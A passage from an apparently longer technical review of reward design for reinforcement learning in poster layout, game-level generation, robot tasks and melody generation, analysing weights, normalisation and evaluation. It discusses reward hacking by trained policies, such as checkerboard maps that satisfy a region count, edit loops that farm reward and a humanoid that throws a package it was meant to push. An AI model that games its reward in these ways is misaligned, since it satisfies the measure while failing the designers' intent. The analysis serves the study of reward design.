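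The right method depends on what the third score measures. A may be excellent if the score measures resemblance to an earlier poster, but A is useless as an advertisement if the score measures the accuracy of the text. The researchers call their measurements complementary rather than mandatory, which suits the aesthetic scores better than text accuracy, because a flyer with the wrong date has failed.

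Multiplying the scores also means that if one score is zero for every version in a group, all the products are zero and GRPO learns nothing from that group. Le and Song's alignment score had this problem because it multiplied position by size. One compromise is to average most of the scores and multiply the result by the few that are essential.

### Higher scores, unchanged intent

On 100 designs that the model had not trained on, the composite score rose from 0.398 to 0.559 with FLUX.1 and from 0.560 to 0.647 with FLUX.2. The researchers put the highest attainable score at 0.758, so training closed a little under half of the gap with either generator. (They attribute this ceiling to the three comparisons with the original design, but by the printed formulas an exact copy would score 1 on all three.)

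The two element counts account for about three-fifths of both gains. Text accuracy rose from 0.446 to 0.643 with FLUX.1 but stayed at 0.87 with FLUX.2, which already rendered most text correctly. LPIPS and SSIM scores fell slightly with both generators. The researchers rightly respond that a brief allows many valid designs, but that is also a reason to doubt terms that reward resemblance to one of them.

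The composite is also the training reward, so these gains show that the policy learned what it was trained to do. For a more independent check, the researchers trained a separate model to look at a design and describe its purpose, message, audience and tone. GPT-5.5 then rated how well this description matched the real intent. This rating, which the researchers name as their primary measure, rose from 52.5 to 52.7 with FLUX.1 but fell from 65.0 to 61.6 with FLUX.2. Measures of word overlap mostly rose by about a point, and the researchers conclude from these that training largely preserved the intent, despite the lower rating with FLUX.2.

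FLUX.1 after training and FLUX.2 before training have almost the same composite score, 0.559 and 0.560, but their intent ratings are 52.7 and 65.0. The composite therefore does not measure most of what makes FLUX.2's designs easier to understand. No people rated the images, so it is unclear how much of this difference a reader would notice.

The researchers also removed one group of measurements at a time, training on only 50 designs with FLUX.1. The composite score was 0.530 with the full reward, 0.523 without the counts, 0.498 without the five perceptual scores, and 0.491 without colour and text. Some loss is inevitable, because the test still includes the group that training left out. Removing the counts made surprisingly little difference, given that they supply most of the gain in the full experiment. Other terms may improve the counts as a side effect, or the result may be noise, since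 every experiment used a single random seed.

### Do the weights matter?

Another experiment raised the combined weight of colour, text and counts from two-thirds to 90%. This version scored 0.508, compared with 0.530 for the version with the usual weights. The weight on text rose from 16.7% to 30% and the weight on each count from 16.7% to 22%, but text accuracy and both counts got worse. Colour improved, although its weight fell slightly to 16%.

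The researchers' version of GRPO adds up the weighted scores and rescales only the total, so the weights can change which design gets the higher advantage. This contradicts their claim that hand-tuned weights are largely redundant because GRPO already rescales each measurement by its spread within the group. Suppose one poster scores 0.7 for text and 0.4 for colour, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the totals are 0.55 and 0.60, which rescaling turns into advantages of −1 and +1. With 80% of the weight on text, the totals are 0.64 and 0.54, and the advantages are reversed.

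Rescaling the total reward does not give its terms equal influence either, so *MO-GRPO* (2025), *Multi-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) normalise each term separately, as Pan and colleagues did for slides.

Recomputing both totals from the published scores with the skewed weights gives 0.525 for the policy trained on those weights and 0.558 for the one trained on the usual weights. The second policy thus does better on the skewed reward than the policy trained on it. By Ng's helicopter test, this points to a fault in the training rather than in the weights. The skewed reward may have been harder to learn from, or one of the two runs may have been lucky. Neither explanation makes the weights redundant, and without human ratings the experiment can't show which weights lead to better posters.

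### Geometry and a designer's example

*GDB-Reward* reproduces existing designs, so it can compare each image with the design it is meant to match. When the task is to create an original layout, this comparison penalises good layouts that differ from the reference. *LLMs as Layout Designers* (Li, Petrangeli and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison a small part of the total reward.

Their system, LaySPA, trains a seven-billion-parameter language model to place texts, logos and underlays (panels behind text) on a poster's background picture. The model never sees the picture. It receives only a list of boxes around the most eye-catching regions, which it should leave uncovered. The reward for a layout is

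0.1 × format + 0.8 × layout quality + 0.1 × IoU with a designer's layout

Li and colleagues keep the last weight low to encourage variety. The format score rises in steps, from 0.1 for an answer with a missing part to 1 for an answer with the right number and types of elements. This gives a model some credit for getting closer before it can produce a valid answer.

Layout quality combines five scores, which measure collisions, alignment, distribution over the poster, evenness of vertical spacing, and whether each underlay sits behind exactly one text. Li and colleagues do not state their separate weights. The alignment and distribution scores conflict, because alignment is higher when the elements' centres vary less in position, while distribution is higher when the elements spread out more and occupy more cells of a three-by-three grid. The weights of these two scores therefore determine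 whether the model gathers elements together or scatters them.

The collision score is one minus the IoU of two boxes, so the penalty is light when a small element overlaps a much larger one. If a logo covering 2% of the poster sits entirely on a face covering 40%, their IoU is 0.05 and the score is 0.95. Le and Song's overlap measure, which divides by the area of the smaller box, would give this logo the full penalty.

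A term's weight can also differ greatly from its influence. Suppose the layouts sampled for one background have a standard deviation of 0.05 in quality and 0.3 in IoU, which measures resemblance to the designer's layout. Multiplied by their weights of 0.8 and 0.1, these become 0.04 and 0.03. IoU then has three-quarters as much influence on the ranking as quality, despite having an eighth of the weight. Anyone who wants each term's influence to match its weight has to measure these spreads during training.

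On one of two poster collections, training raised the alignment score from 0.319 to 0.597 and the spacing score from 0.326 to 0.569. The distribution score rose only from 0.253 to 0.317, as expected if alignment works against distribution. Li and colleagues also report three standard measures from earlier research, but these closely resemble the training terms.

| System | Overlap (lower is better) | Underlays behind content (higher is better) | Important regions covered (lower is better) |
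|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.0474 | 0.573 | 0.162 |
| LaySPA | 0.0257 | 0.699 | 0.149 |
| PosterLlama | 0.0024 | 0.992 | 0.148 |
| Designers' posters | 0.0003 | 0.993 | 0.138 |

PosterLlama learned by copying designers' layouts, and it can see the background. Li and colleagues call LaySPA's performance comparable, which is fair for the last column, but LaySPA's overlap is more than ten times as high. However, LaySPA used only 3,000 example layouts, compared with PosterLlama's 48,000. Li and colleagues report no human ratings and no results for other weights, so they don't show that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 is a good choice. Changing the weights also wouldn't tell the model what the picture shows. A later paper on LaySPA, *From Pixels to Policies* (2026), lists the precomputed regions as a limitation, and also that the model produces a layout in one go.

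### Geometry first, appearance second

*PosterCopilot* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for geometry and then for appearance, which avoided having to weight one against the other. The model is given the pictures and text to arrange, and chooses each element's position, size and layer. It first learned to copy layouts from a collection of 160,000 posters, then was trained with a hand-written geometry reward, and finally with a learned judge of appearance.

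The geometry reward compares each box with the designer's. For position it uses

IoU − ρ²/c²

where ρ is the distance between the two centres and c is the diagonal of the smallest box that contains both. The second term gives feedback even when the boxes don't touch. Suppose both boxes are 0.2 by 0.2, side by side, with their centres 0.3 apart. Their IoU is zero, but the formula gives −0.31. If the box moves 0.05 closer, the IoU is still zero and the formula gives −0.26. Le and Song's alignment score could not distinguish between such positions once a box was too far away.

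Other terms penalise errors in size and changes in an element's width-to-height ratio. The ratio penalty uses the logarithm of the change, so it is the same for a photograph stretched to twice its proper width as for one squeezed to half.

In the last stage, Wei and colleagues dropped the geometry terms and kept only a format check. VisualQuality-R1, a model trained to rate general image quality, scored the finished poster.

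| After training stage | IoU with designer's layout | Layer-order errors | Distortion of proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.311 | 3.38 | 0.699 |
| Geometry reward | 0.347 | 1.72 | 0.061 |
| Appearance judge | 0.342 | 0.56 | 0.045 |

Reinforcement learning with the format check alone barely changed the three figures from their values after copying, leaving them at 0.317, 3.29 and 0.707, so the geometry terms produced the improvement in the second row. The last row is more surprising, because layer order and proportions kept improving without a rule for them. When Pan and colleagues removed a rule from their slide reward, the fault it measured became worse than before training. Here the faults may have kept shrinking because the judge gives lower scores to posters with stretched or hidden pictures. The slight fall in IoU is not a problem, since the last stage is meant to find good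 layouts other than the designer's.

More than 40 people with a background in graphic design made 750 judgements comparing posters from the finished PosterCopilot system with those of six other systems. On average, they preferred PosterCopilot's posters to each rival's in over 74% of cases. But nobody compared posters from before and after the last stage, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge improved the posters' appearance. Wei and colleagues regret the lack of a judge made for posters.

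A reward can also add a learned judge's score to hand-written terms. In *Seeing is Improving*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that places text on a picture, looks at the result and revises it until it judges the result satisfactory. The reward for the last version adds a learned layout score to two measures of text accuracy. One measure uses the text recognized in the finished image and the other uses the text in the layout code, so text that is present but illegible earns only part of the reward for accuracy.

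Guo and colleagues compared this simple reward with a hand-written reward for every round. In the per-round version, the first draft earned credit for beating the group's average, and each revision earned twice its improvement on the best earlier draft. There was also a bonus for ending on the best draft and a term to prevent the model from stopping too early. The two methods performed alike for about 250 training steps, after which the per-round reward stopped helping. In the end, revisions raised the learned layout score by 0.060 under the simple reward and 0.031 under the per-round reward.

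They conclude that rewarding each round invites reward hacking, but their formula has a more specific fault. As printed, the term against stopping early is

−2 × (score − best final score in the group) × max(0, 4 − rounds)

The first bracket is never positive, so the term is never negative. A layout that is final after a single round and scores 0.2 below the group's best gets a bonus of 1.2, while the best layout gets no bonus. If the formula is only a misprint, the paper's conclusion may hold. If the training code contained the same formula, it rewarded the model for stopping early with a poor layout, and the experiment is weak evidence about rewards for individual rounds in general.

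### People choosing rewards

None of these projects studied how its designers chose the weights. The best evidence of how well people choose weights comes from Hungry-Thirsty, the grid game that Booth and colleagues used to watch practitioners write rewards. An agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and must then walk to the water in another corner. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry.

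In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) trained agents on many of the rewards people had written for the game. Each reward consists of four numbers, apparently for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. With −5, 0, 3.25 and 5, agents avoided hunger for 31.6 steps on average. When the second number was 1.5 instead of 0, the average was 1.2 steps.

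Both rewards put the four situations in the same sensible order. But with the second, an agent that stays by the water and drinks earns about 1.5 points per step. Suppose the food is six squares away. On a typical trip, the agent earns 1.5 points for each of six steps to the food, earns 5 for each of ten steps of eating, and loses 5 for each of six thirsty steps back to the water. The total is 29 points in 22 steps, or 1.3 per step, so the agent does better if it never eats. If being only hungry is worth 0, staying by the water earns nothing, while the trip still earns 0.9 per step.

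Most of Booth and colleagues' participants judged each situation on its own, which hides this mistake. It is just as easy to make with a program that edits a slide step by step, because an untidy but tolerable slide can earn reward at every step. It can't occur in *GDB-Reward* or LaySPA, which score each design once. Their difficulty is deciding how much of one quality to trade for another, which doesn't arise in Hungry-Thirsty because only one quality counts there.

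Booth and colleagues found that a reward can suit one algorithm and fail with another. This applies more widely, because people adjust a reward's numbers until one particular learner succeeds. Someone who tunes a design reward until FLUX.1 produces good posters may have to start again with FLUX.2.

To catch a bad reward before training, Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of finished attempts, the reward function ranks the same attempts by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

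(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In an endless task, adding a potential-based bonus to the reward doesn't change the result if all the attempts start in the same state.

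The coefficient could also help choose between an average, a product and a minimum. Suppose a client ranks the four designs from the earlier table D, B, C, A, because the third score measures text accuracy. The average orders two pairs as the client does, reverses three and ties one, for a coefficient of −1/√30, or −0.18. The minimum ties one pair and orders the rest as the client does, which gives 0.91. The product matches the client's full ranking, which gives 1. A client who ranks D last would favour the average.

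Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient by repeatedly choosing the better of two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They could always see 12 attempts ranked by a supposed expert. With only the reward functions and these attempts, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they also had the coefficient and 95% when they had both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient, rating their workload 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale.

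The test was easier than tuning for taste in several ways. The "expert" was the game's own score, which is always consistent and also determined which choices counted as correct. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained with one learned to eat, while those trained with the other stayed hungry almost throughout. This is a much larger difference than between two reasonable sets of weights for a poster. The participants also chose between existing reward functions instead of writing their own, and the results don't include the time spent ranking the attempts.

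A person has to rank the posters, and another person may well rank them differently, as happened with the network drawings. A designer could calculate the coefficient separately for each rater, which would at least show whose taste a set of weights represents. Twelve examples give only a rough estimate of the coefficient. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from sets of 12 had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 attempts, compared with 0.93 for sets of 25.

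The examples also have to include the kinds of failure training might produce. Muslimani and colleagues took their examples from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores. If a designer ranked only ordinary slides, the original AeSlides formula might match the ranking perfectly, because none of the slides would have their last lines hidden to fit the page.

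## Game levels: paying for each improvement

A game level has to be playable as well as enjoyable. If no route leads from the player to the exit, the level is broken however good its design seems, and a program can check this. Developers have long written programs that make levels, which is called procedural content generation. Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues (2020), in *PCGRL*, were to their knowledge the first to use reinforcement learning to generate levels.

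The levels are grids of tiles such as wall, floor, key or enemy. An episode starts from a random grid, and the policy changes one tile at a time. After each change, the reward reflects how far the level moved towards hand-written goals. The episode ends when the level meets all the goals or the policy reaches its edit limit. This approach needs no example levels, so it suits new games that have none.

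### The reward for one edit

Khalifa and colleagues tried three games. Binary is a plain maze of wall and floor. Zelda is a simplified dungeon in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding enemies. In Sokoban, the player pushes crates onto marked targets. *Learning Controllable Content Generators* (Earle, Edwards and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the exact ranges for Zelda's enemies.

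| Game | What the program measures | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Separate regions of floor | 1 |
| Binary | Longest shortest path | At least 20 steps more than at the start |
| Zelda | Players, keys and doors | 1 of each |
| Zelda | Enemies | 2 to 5 |
| Zelda | Distance from player to nearest enemy | At least 5 tiles |
| Zelda | Route from player to key to door | At least 16 steps |
| Sokoban | Players | 1 |
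| Sokoban | Crates and targets | Equal numbers, all within the player's reach |
| Sokoban | Shortest solution found by a solver | At least 18 steps |

The program finds the longest shortest path by computing the shortest route between every pair of floor tiles and taking the longest. A winding corridor therefore scores higher than an open hall.

Khalifa and colleagues don't print the weights of these terms. Earle and colleagues weight regions and path length equally in Binary, and write the reward as

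r = (distance from the targets before the edit) − (distance from the targets after it)

where the distance adds up the gaps between each measurement and its target. An edit that closes the gap earns points, and one that widens it loses them.

Suppose the only floor on a map is two corridors, one of eight tiles and one of six, in line with each other and separated by one wall tile. These form two regions, and the longest shortest path is seven steps, from one end of the longer corridor to the other. The policy then turns the wall tile into floor, which creates a single corridor of 15 tiles with a longest shortest path of 14 steps. The number of regions is now one closer to its target and the path length is seven closer, so the edit earns 8 points.

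If the policy then builds a wall in the middle of the long corridor, it leaves two corridors of seven tiles each. The path falls from 14 steps to 6 and the level again has two regions, so the reward is −8 − 1 = −9.

Removing a wall can also lower the score. Suppose the 15 tiles form a U instead, with two parallel arms of seven tiles and one tile joining them at the bottom. The path from tip to tip is again 14 steps. Opening the wall tile between the tips turns the U into a ring of 16 tiles, where no two tiles are more than eight steps apart. The reward for this edit is therefore −6, whereas a rule such as "reward new openings" would have scored it as an improvement. The program measures the whole map again after each edit, so the reward includes effects far from the tile that changed.

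### Why losses have to count

If the policy puts the wall back between the two straight corridors, it loses the 8 points it had gained. With a bonus that counts only improvements, it would keep those points and could earn them again by reopening the wall. The maze has 14 by 14 tiles, and Khalifa and colleagues allow changes to 20% of them during training, or 39 edits, which limits how often the policy can repeat this loop. If every change uses one edit, the policy can open the wall 20 times and close it 19 times, for 160 points. A solution that lengthens the path by 20 steps and joins the two regions earns only 21 points and ends the episode.

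With signed changes, gains and losses cancel as in potential-based shaping, and the loop's 39 edits earn 8 points in total. Unlike in potential-based shaping, though, the changes are the entire reward here, so the quality of the final map has to stay in the sum.

The Stanford slide editor also received its alignment score again at every step, which would cause a different problem in a game that ends on success. Suppose a level's quality runs from 0 to 1 and the policy receives the current quality as its reward after each edit. With 50 steps left, a policy that stays at 0.9 earns 45 points, while one that finishes the level earns 1 point and ends the episode. If the reward is instead the signed change in quality, finishing earns 0.1 and waiting earns nothing. The designer also wouldn't need an over-alignment penalty like the slide editor's, because damaging a finished part of the level already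 lowers the reward by the amount of quality lost.

Signed changes don't determine how to weight the terms against each other. With equal weights, adding a second key to a Zelda level lowers the reward by 1, while adding two steps to an unfinished route raises it by 2. A level that breaks the game's rules can then score higher than a legal one with a slightly shorter route. The success test would reject that level, but the reward would still have pushed the policy toward it. A designer can raise the weight on the keys or multiply the score by a yes-or-no check of the rules. Multiplying by the check makes the reward sparse again, because random grids almost never have exactly one player, one key and one door.

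### Edit limits and variety

A policy that is allowed to change every tile gains no extra reward by making more than one level, because the reward function scores each map separately. Khalifa and colleagues expect such a policy to end up drawing the same zigzag maze whatever the starting grid, since that maze best meets the goal they set.

They therefore limited the policy to 39 changes, so it has to work with the random grid it was given. The finished mazes differ because the starting grids did. *Learning Controllable 3D Level Generators* (2022) attributes the original system's variety to combining random starts with a limit on edits.

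How much variety the limit guarantees is easy to calculate. If half the tiles of each starting grid are floor, two grids differ on average in 98 of their 196 tiles. Thirty-nine edits to each can remove at most 78 of those differences, so at least 20 remain. At a limit of 25% the guarantee disappears. (The real starting grids are less evenly mixed, so the true figures differ by game.)

The limit on edits also changes what the policy learns. Khalifa and colleagues compare it to a discount factor, because a policy allowed few edits learns to take quick gains, while one allowed many can follow a longer plan. A policy trained under a tight limit may therefore never discover a good level that requires clearing a large area first.

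After training, they lifted the limit to see whether the policies would overwrite everything. Most still changed only a modest share of the map. This is good evidence that the policies respond to the starting grid, but the variety comes largely from random noise, and a player may not notice it. Earle and colleagues measure variety as the share of tiles that differ between levels. A zigzag maze and a copy of it shifted down one row would feel the same to someone walking through them, but they score above 0.9 out of 1 because nearly every floor tile becomes wall and nearly every wall tile becomes floor.

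Earle and colleagues replaced the tight limit with targets that change. The program draws a random target at the start of each episode, such as a path of 0 to 112 steps, where 112 is the length they give for the best zigzag. The policy isn't given the target, only whether each measurement should rise, fall or stay the same. Its reward is the amount by which the measurements move towards the target, and is negative if they move away. One trained policy can then make short or long mazes on request, and may change as many tiles as the map contains. *IPCGRL* (2025) replaces the numerical request with an instruction in words.

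### What the policies learned

The policy can edit in three ways. In the "narrow" version, the program picks a random square and the policy decides what to put there, or skips it. In the "turtle" version, the policy walks from square to square and can change squares on the way. In the "wide" version, it may change any square at any step.

Khalifa and colleagues trained three policies for each combination of game and editing method, using PPO and 100 million steps per policy. Each policy then edited 40 random grids under limits of 0% to 100% on the share of tiles it could change. A level counted as successful if it met every goal for its game. The paper plots the success rates as curves but doesn't list the values. Random editing never succeeded. In Binary, all three methods did well once they had enough edits. In Zelda, the narrow method fell behind because it mostly made otherwise sound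 levels with routes shorter than 16 steps. In Sokoban, the wide method did worse than it had in the other two games. No policy needed to change more than 40% of the tiles, twice the limit used in training, to make a successful level.

Like the slide editor, these policies started from random behaviour and used PPO with feedback on each edit. They learned, which shows that this combination can work. But they trained for a hundred times as many steps as the first version of the slide editor, and many were still improving when training stopped.

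Khalifa and colleagues attribute most of the failures to causes other than the goals. The narrow version has to wait until the program happens to pick the square it needs, and the wide version's critic was probably too small for Sokoban. But the Sokoban reward also has a weakness, since it relies on a solver that limits its search depth for speed. The reward can't distinguish a level too hard for this solver from one with no solution, so it gives no credit for the hardest puzzles, even though it is meant to encourage longer ones. The policies produced many playable levels but few difficult ones. Khalifa and colleagues suggest longer training and a stronger solver.

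### What a playable level still lacks

In the Zelda levels that Earle and colleagues generated, long routes tend to come from one repeated pattern, in which the player walks down a corridor to fetch the key and then back to reach the door. This adds steps, but hardly anyone would call it good dungeon design. Earle and colleagues treat route length and distance to the nearest enemy as possible stand-ins for difficulty. Neither measures whether the level teaches the player something, builds tension or contains a surprise.

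Rewarding the policy for more regions produced an even easier solution. Floor tiles that touch only at the corners count as separate regions, so the policy covered parts of the map with a checkerboard of wall and floor. On a 14 by 14 map this can create up to 98 regions, each a single square that nobody can enter. This satisfied the reward formula, and the policy learned to do it sooner than it learned to build long paths. A level designer who asks for ten regions presumably wants ten rooms. A minimum region size would close the loophole, but someone would have to look at the maps first to know it was needed.

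The way of editing also affected the style of the levels, which the reward did not measure. In Binary, the three versions succeeded about equally often but produced recognisably different mazes. The turtle version tended to update the map in a spiral, the wide version stayed closest to the starting pattern, and the narrow version gave the most varied results. A designer who prefers one of these styles can't tell from the reward which version to use.

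Game-playing programs can supply the score, which avoids the need to write such goals. Earle and colleagues mention work in which a policy learns to build levels that are neither too easy nor too hard for the policies playing them. This measures difficulty instead of guessing it, but doesn't show whether a level is interesting. Every change to the level-maker also requires players skilled enough to test the new levels.

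### Letting a language model write the formula

*PCGRL+* (2024) reports that few people have adopted the method and lists three possible reasons: rewards are difficult to design, training is long, and policies settle on a single solution. Several groups have tried having a language model write the reward. The model writes ordinary code, so the reward is still rule-based.

This work follows the approach of Eureka, a 2023 system for training simulated robots that automates the trial and error most human designers rely on to write reward functions. A language model reads the task and writes several candidate reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. The system keeps the best candidates and gives the language model statistics, such as how each term of the reward changed during training, which it uses to write the next set.

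Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to level generation in *ChatPCG*. Their language model writes a reward function for content in a cooperative multiplayer game, and a reinforcement learning agent trains on it. They claim only that the results suggest the language model can understand a game's mechanics well enough to tailor content to it. ChatPCG adjusts its code to fit the game but gets no feedback from the finished levels.

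A 2025 extension called PCGRLLM adds that feedback. First, the language model turns a written instruction into reward code. An agent trains on the code and produces levels. The system then compares the code with what happened in the game environment and adjusts it. Finally, it analyses the levels and describes what to improve, which starts the next round. For example, if the instruction asks for a cave where bats guard the only way out, the first version of the code might count one exit and four bats, and the agent might put all the bats in a far corner. The counts would be correct, so checking them alone would not reveal the problem, but feedback on the levels could lead to a term for the distance between the bats and the exit.

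### The Reward Design Agent

The most detailed evidence for adding such feedback comes from robotics. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how Eureka fails when the way a task is done matters as well as its end result. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid learned to throw the package to the target instead, because Eureka receives only numbers, which did not distinguish throwing from pushing.

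The Reward Design Agent, or RDA, uses OpenAI's GPT-5, which reads images as well as text, and works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as "stand behind the package".
2. It writes several reward functions in code. Each is a weighted sum with one term per subtask, for example a term that grows as the humanoid gets closer to the package.
3. The system trains a policy on each reward function and records videos of the results.
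4. GPT-5 watches the videos, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. The reward function whose policy has the highest average score wins the round.
5. GPT-5 rewrites unclear subtasks. "Contact the package" might become "maintain contact with both hands", and "push" might become "push gently".
6. It then revises the winning code by changing weights, reshaping terms or adding new ones, and the next round begins.

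A run has five rounds. On the 12 tabletop tasks of ManiSkill, a benchmark in which a robot arm does things like plugging in a charger, each round tests four reward functions, so a run trains 20 policies. If each policy gets the full 50 million steps, the run uses a billion steps. Removing the human author therefore saves labour but requires a great deal of computing.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with three alternatives: a yes-or-no reward for success, the dense rewards that the benchmarks' human designers wrote, and Eureka with the same language model and computing budget. They measured the success rate with each benchmark's own test, such as whether the object is close enough to its target. They also measured an alignment rate, which is meant to show whether the policy did the task in the way the instruction described.

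On the tabletop tasks, RDA reached an alignment rate of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.90. Eureka also clearly beat the human-written rewards there, although only RDA solved the charger task. On four harder tasks for a humanoid, the human-written rewards mostly failed. RDA and Eureka succeeded about equally often, but RDA followed the instructions more closely. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA's success rate was lower than Eureka's on some tasks, and base their case for RDA on alignment.

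These results are strong evidence that a language model can write better dense rewards for such tasks than the ones in the benchmarks. The simulator measures success the same way regardless of who wrote the reward. However, the human designers didn't get five rounds of revision with the same learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show that the language model would still have done better if they had.

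### Who decides that a reward is better

The evidence on alignment is weaker because it comes from another language model. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, watched five videos of each policy and rated every video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. RDA had spent five rounds selecting reward functions whose videos GPT-5 scored highly, while Eureka had selected them using numerical measures. If the two OpenAI models share preferences or miss the same errors, RDA would score well with GPT-4.1 even where a person saw no improvement. This concern is smaller because GPT-5 scored single subtasks while GPT-4.1 scored the whole instruction, and because the difference between throwing a package and pushing it is easy to see. Human raters could settle the matter by watching 960 short clips, which would cover sixteen tasks, four methods, three training runs and five videos per run.

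Lee and colleagues' own definition of the problem shows where the difficulty has gone. They look for the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I)

Here E is the environment, I is the instruction, and L is the learning algorithm, which turns a reward function R into a policy. S scores how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. RDA searches over R and takes L and S as given. The search can fix a reward function that L can't use, but not a poor S, because it uses S to judge which reward functions are improvements.

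An evaluator that only selects among rewards is still safer than one that serves as the reward, just as layout rules for slides are safer as a filter than as a reward. The system uses GPT-5's output only to choose among 20 finished policies and revise the reward code. The designer can read the winning code and reject a term that makes no sense.

Whether the bottleneck disappears therefore depends on how easily someone can recognise a good result. For the Stanford slide editor, S was available from the start because the trainer had the user's true layout. An automatic search could have tried many formulas and kept whichever brought the boxes closest to that layout. A Zelda dungeon is harder to score, because a model that looks at pictures of maps could spot the checkerboards and perhaps the repeated corridors, but the tedium of walking back and forth only shows in play. Automating the reward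 for an enjoyable dungeon would first require a reliable way to score enjoyment, which people also lacked when they wrote the formula themselves.

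## Melodies: music-theory rules held in check by a trained model

Enjoyment is hard to score in melodies, as it is in dungeons, but composition textbooks contain rules that a program can check. For example, a melody should stay in one key, and a large leap should be followed by a move in the opposite direction. A melody can follow all of these rules and still sound like an exercise, because the textbooks are written for readers who already know what tunes sound like. In 2016, researchers at Google Brain tried to supply that knowledge by adding a second term to the reward, based on how likely each note would be in real songs.

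Jaques, Gu and colleagues called their method RL Tuner in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and later renamed it Sequence Tutor. They started with a small network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a format that records notes instead of sound. At each step, which lasts a sixteenth of a bar, the network assigns a probability to each of 38 options: 36 pitches, ending the current note, or doing nothing, which prolongs a note or a rest. Melodies drawn from these probabilities tend to wander or get stuck. In a sample of 100,000 melodies, 63.3% of the notes were in a stretch where one note repeats too often.

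### The rules and their points

Jaques and colleagues took most of their rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint by Robert Gauldin.

| Rule | What earns or loses points |
|---|---|
| Stay in key | Penalty for a note outside the key |
| Begin and end on the key's home note | Reward for playing it on the first beat and within the last four beats |
| Don't repeat a note more than four times in a row | −100 for each excessive repeat, unless a rest or a held note intervenes |
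| Choose suitable intervals | Points favour small steps mixed with some larger harmonious intervals, over awkward intervals and jumps of more than an octave |
| Resolve leaps of a fifth or more | Points for moving back afterwards, penalty for leaping twice in the same direction |
| Reach the highest and lowest notes only once | +3 at the end of the melody |
| Avoid echoes | Penalty if the melody's correlation with itself, shifted by one, two or three beats, exceeds 0.15 |
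| Play motifs | Reward for a bar with at least three different notes, and for repeating such a bar later |

The paper states only the two amounts shown. Jaques and colleagues don't claim the rules are complete, necessary for good music or even interesting. Magenta's 2016 account for general readers, *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, adds that someone with musical training could easily improve the rules.

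### Adding the probability of each note

The reward for a note is

log p + (points from the rules)/c

where p is the probability that the original network gives the note after the melody so far, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The logarithm is zero for a note that is certain and becomes more negative as the note becomes less likely. A fixed copy of the network supplies p, while training changes a second copy, which is the policy.

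Jaques and colleagues set c to 0.5 because it gave the results they liked best, so each rule point counts double. One point then offsets a difference in probability of a factor of e², or about 7.4. Leaving later notes aside, the policy earns more reward by breaking a one-point rule if the offending note is more than 7.4 times as likely as the best note that keeps the rule. The 100-point penalty works as a ban, since no realistic difference in probability could outweigh it.

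Suppose the last four notes of a melody in C major are all G, and we compare four ways to add two more notes. The probabilities and the penalty of 1 for a note out of key are made up, and we ignore the other rules and discounting.

| Next two notes | Probabilities | Rules only | Sum of log p | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, G | 0.6, 0.6 | −200 | −1.0 | −401.0 |
| A, G | 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
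| F sharp, G | 0.05, 0.5 | −1 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| B, E | 0.02, 0.01 | 0 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Under the rules alone, A–G and B–E tie for first place. The second term makes the more familiar A–G the best choice and scores F sharp–G higher than B–E. F sharp is outside the key, but a tune can pass through such a note on the way to its neighbour. Without the rules, the phrase would stay on G.

### Rule-breaking before and after

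Jaques and colleagues trained three versions with different forms of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible note. The Q version uses the reward above. The Ψ version uses a full KL penalty instead of log p alone. The G version leaves the probability out of the estimated values and multiplies it back in when the policy chooses a note. The table gives averages over 100,000 melodies from each version.

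| Behaviour | Before | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes repeated too often | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
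| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The repetition almost disappeared, and motifs became common. Out-of-key notes increased despite the penalty, perhaps because a melody stuck on one note rarely leaves its key.

Melodies with a unique highest note became rarer in all three versions. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the small reward of 3 points, but the discount factor of 0.5 probably matters more. It halves a reward with each step of delay, and a beat has four steps, so 3 points at the end of a melody count for 0.19 one beat earlier and 0.01 two beats earlier. Multiplying the reward by ten would extend its reach by little more than three steps.

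G and Ψ have the same objective, since Ψ's estimated values should equal G's plus log p. Yet 28.7% of G's notes were out of key, compared with 0.6% of Ψ's. The reward can't explain this difference, which must come from how well each version learned.

### What the rules alone would favour

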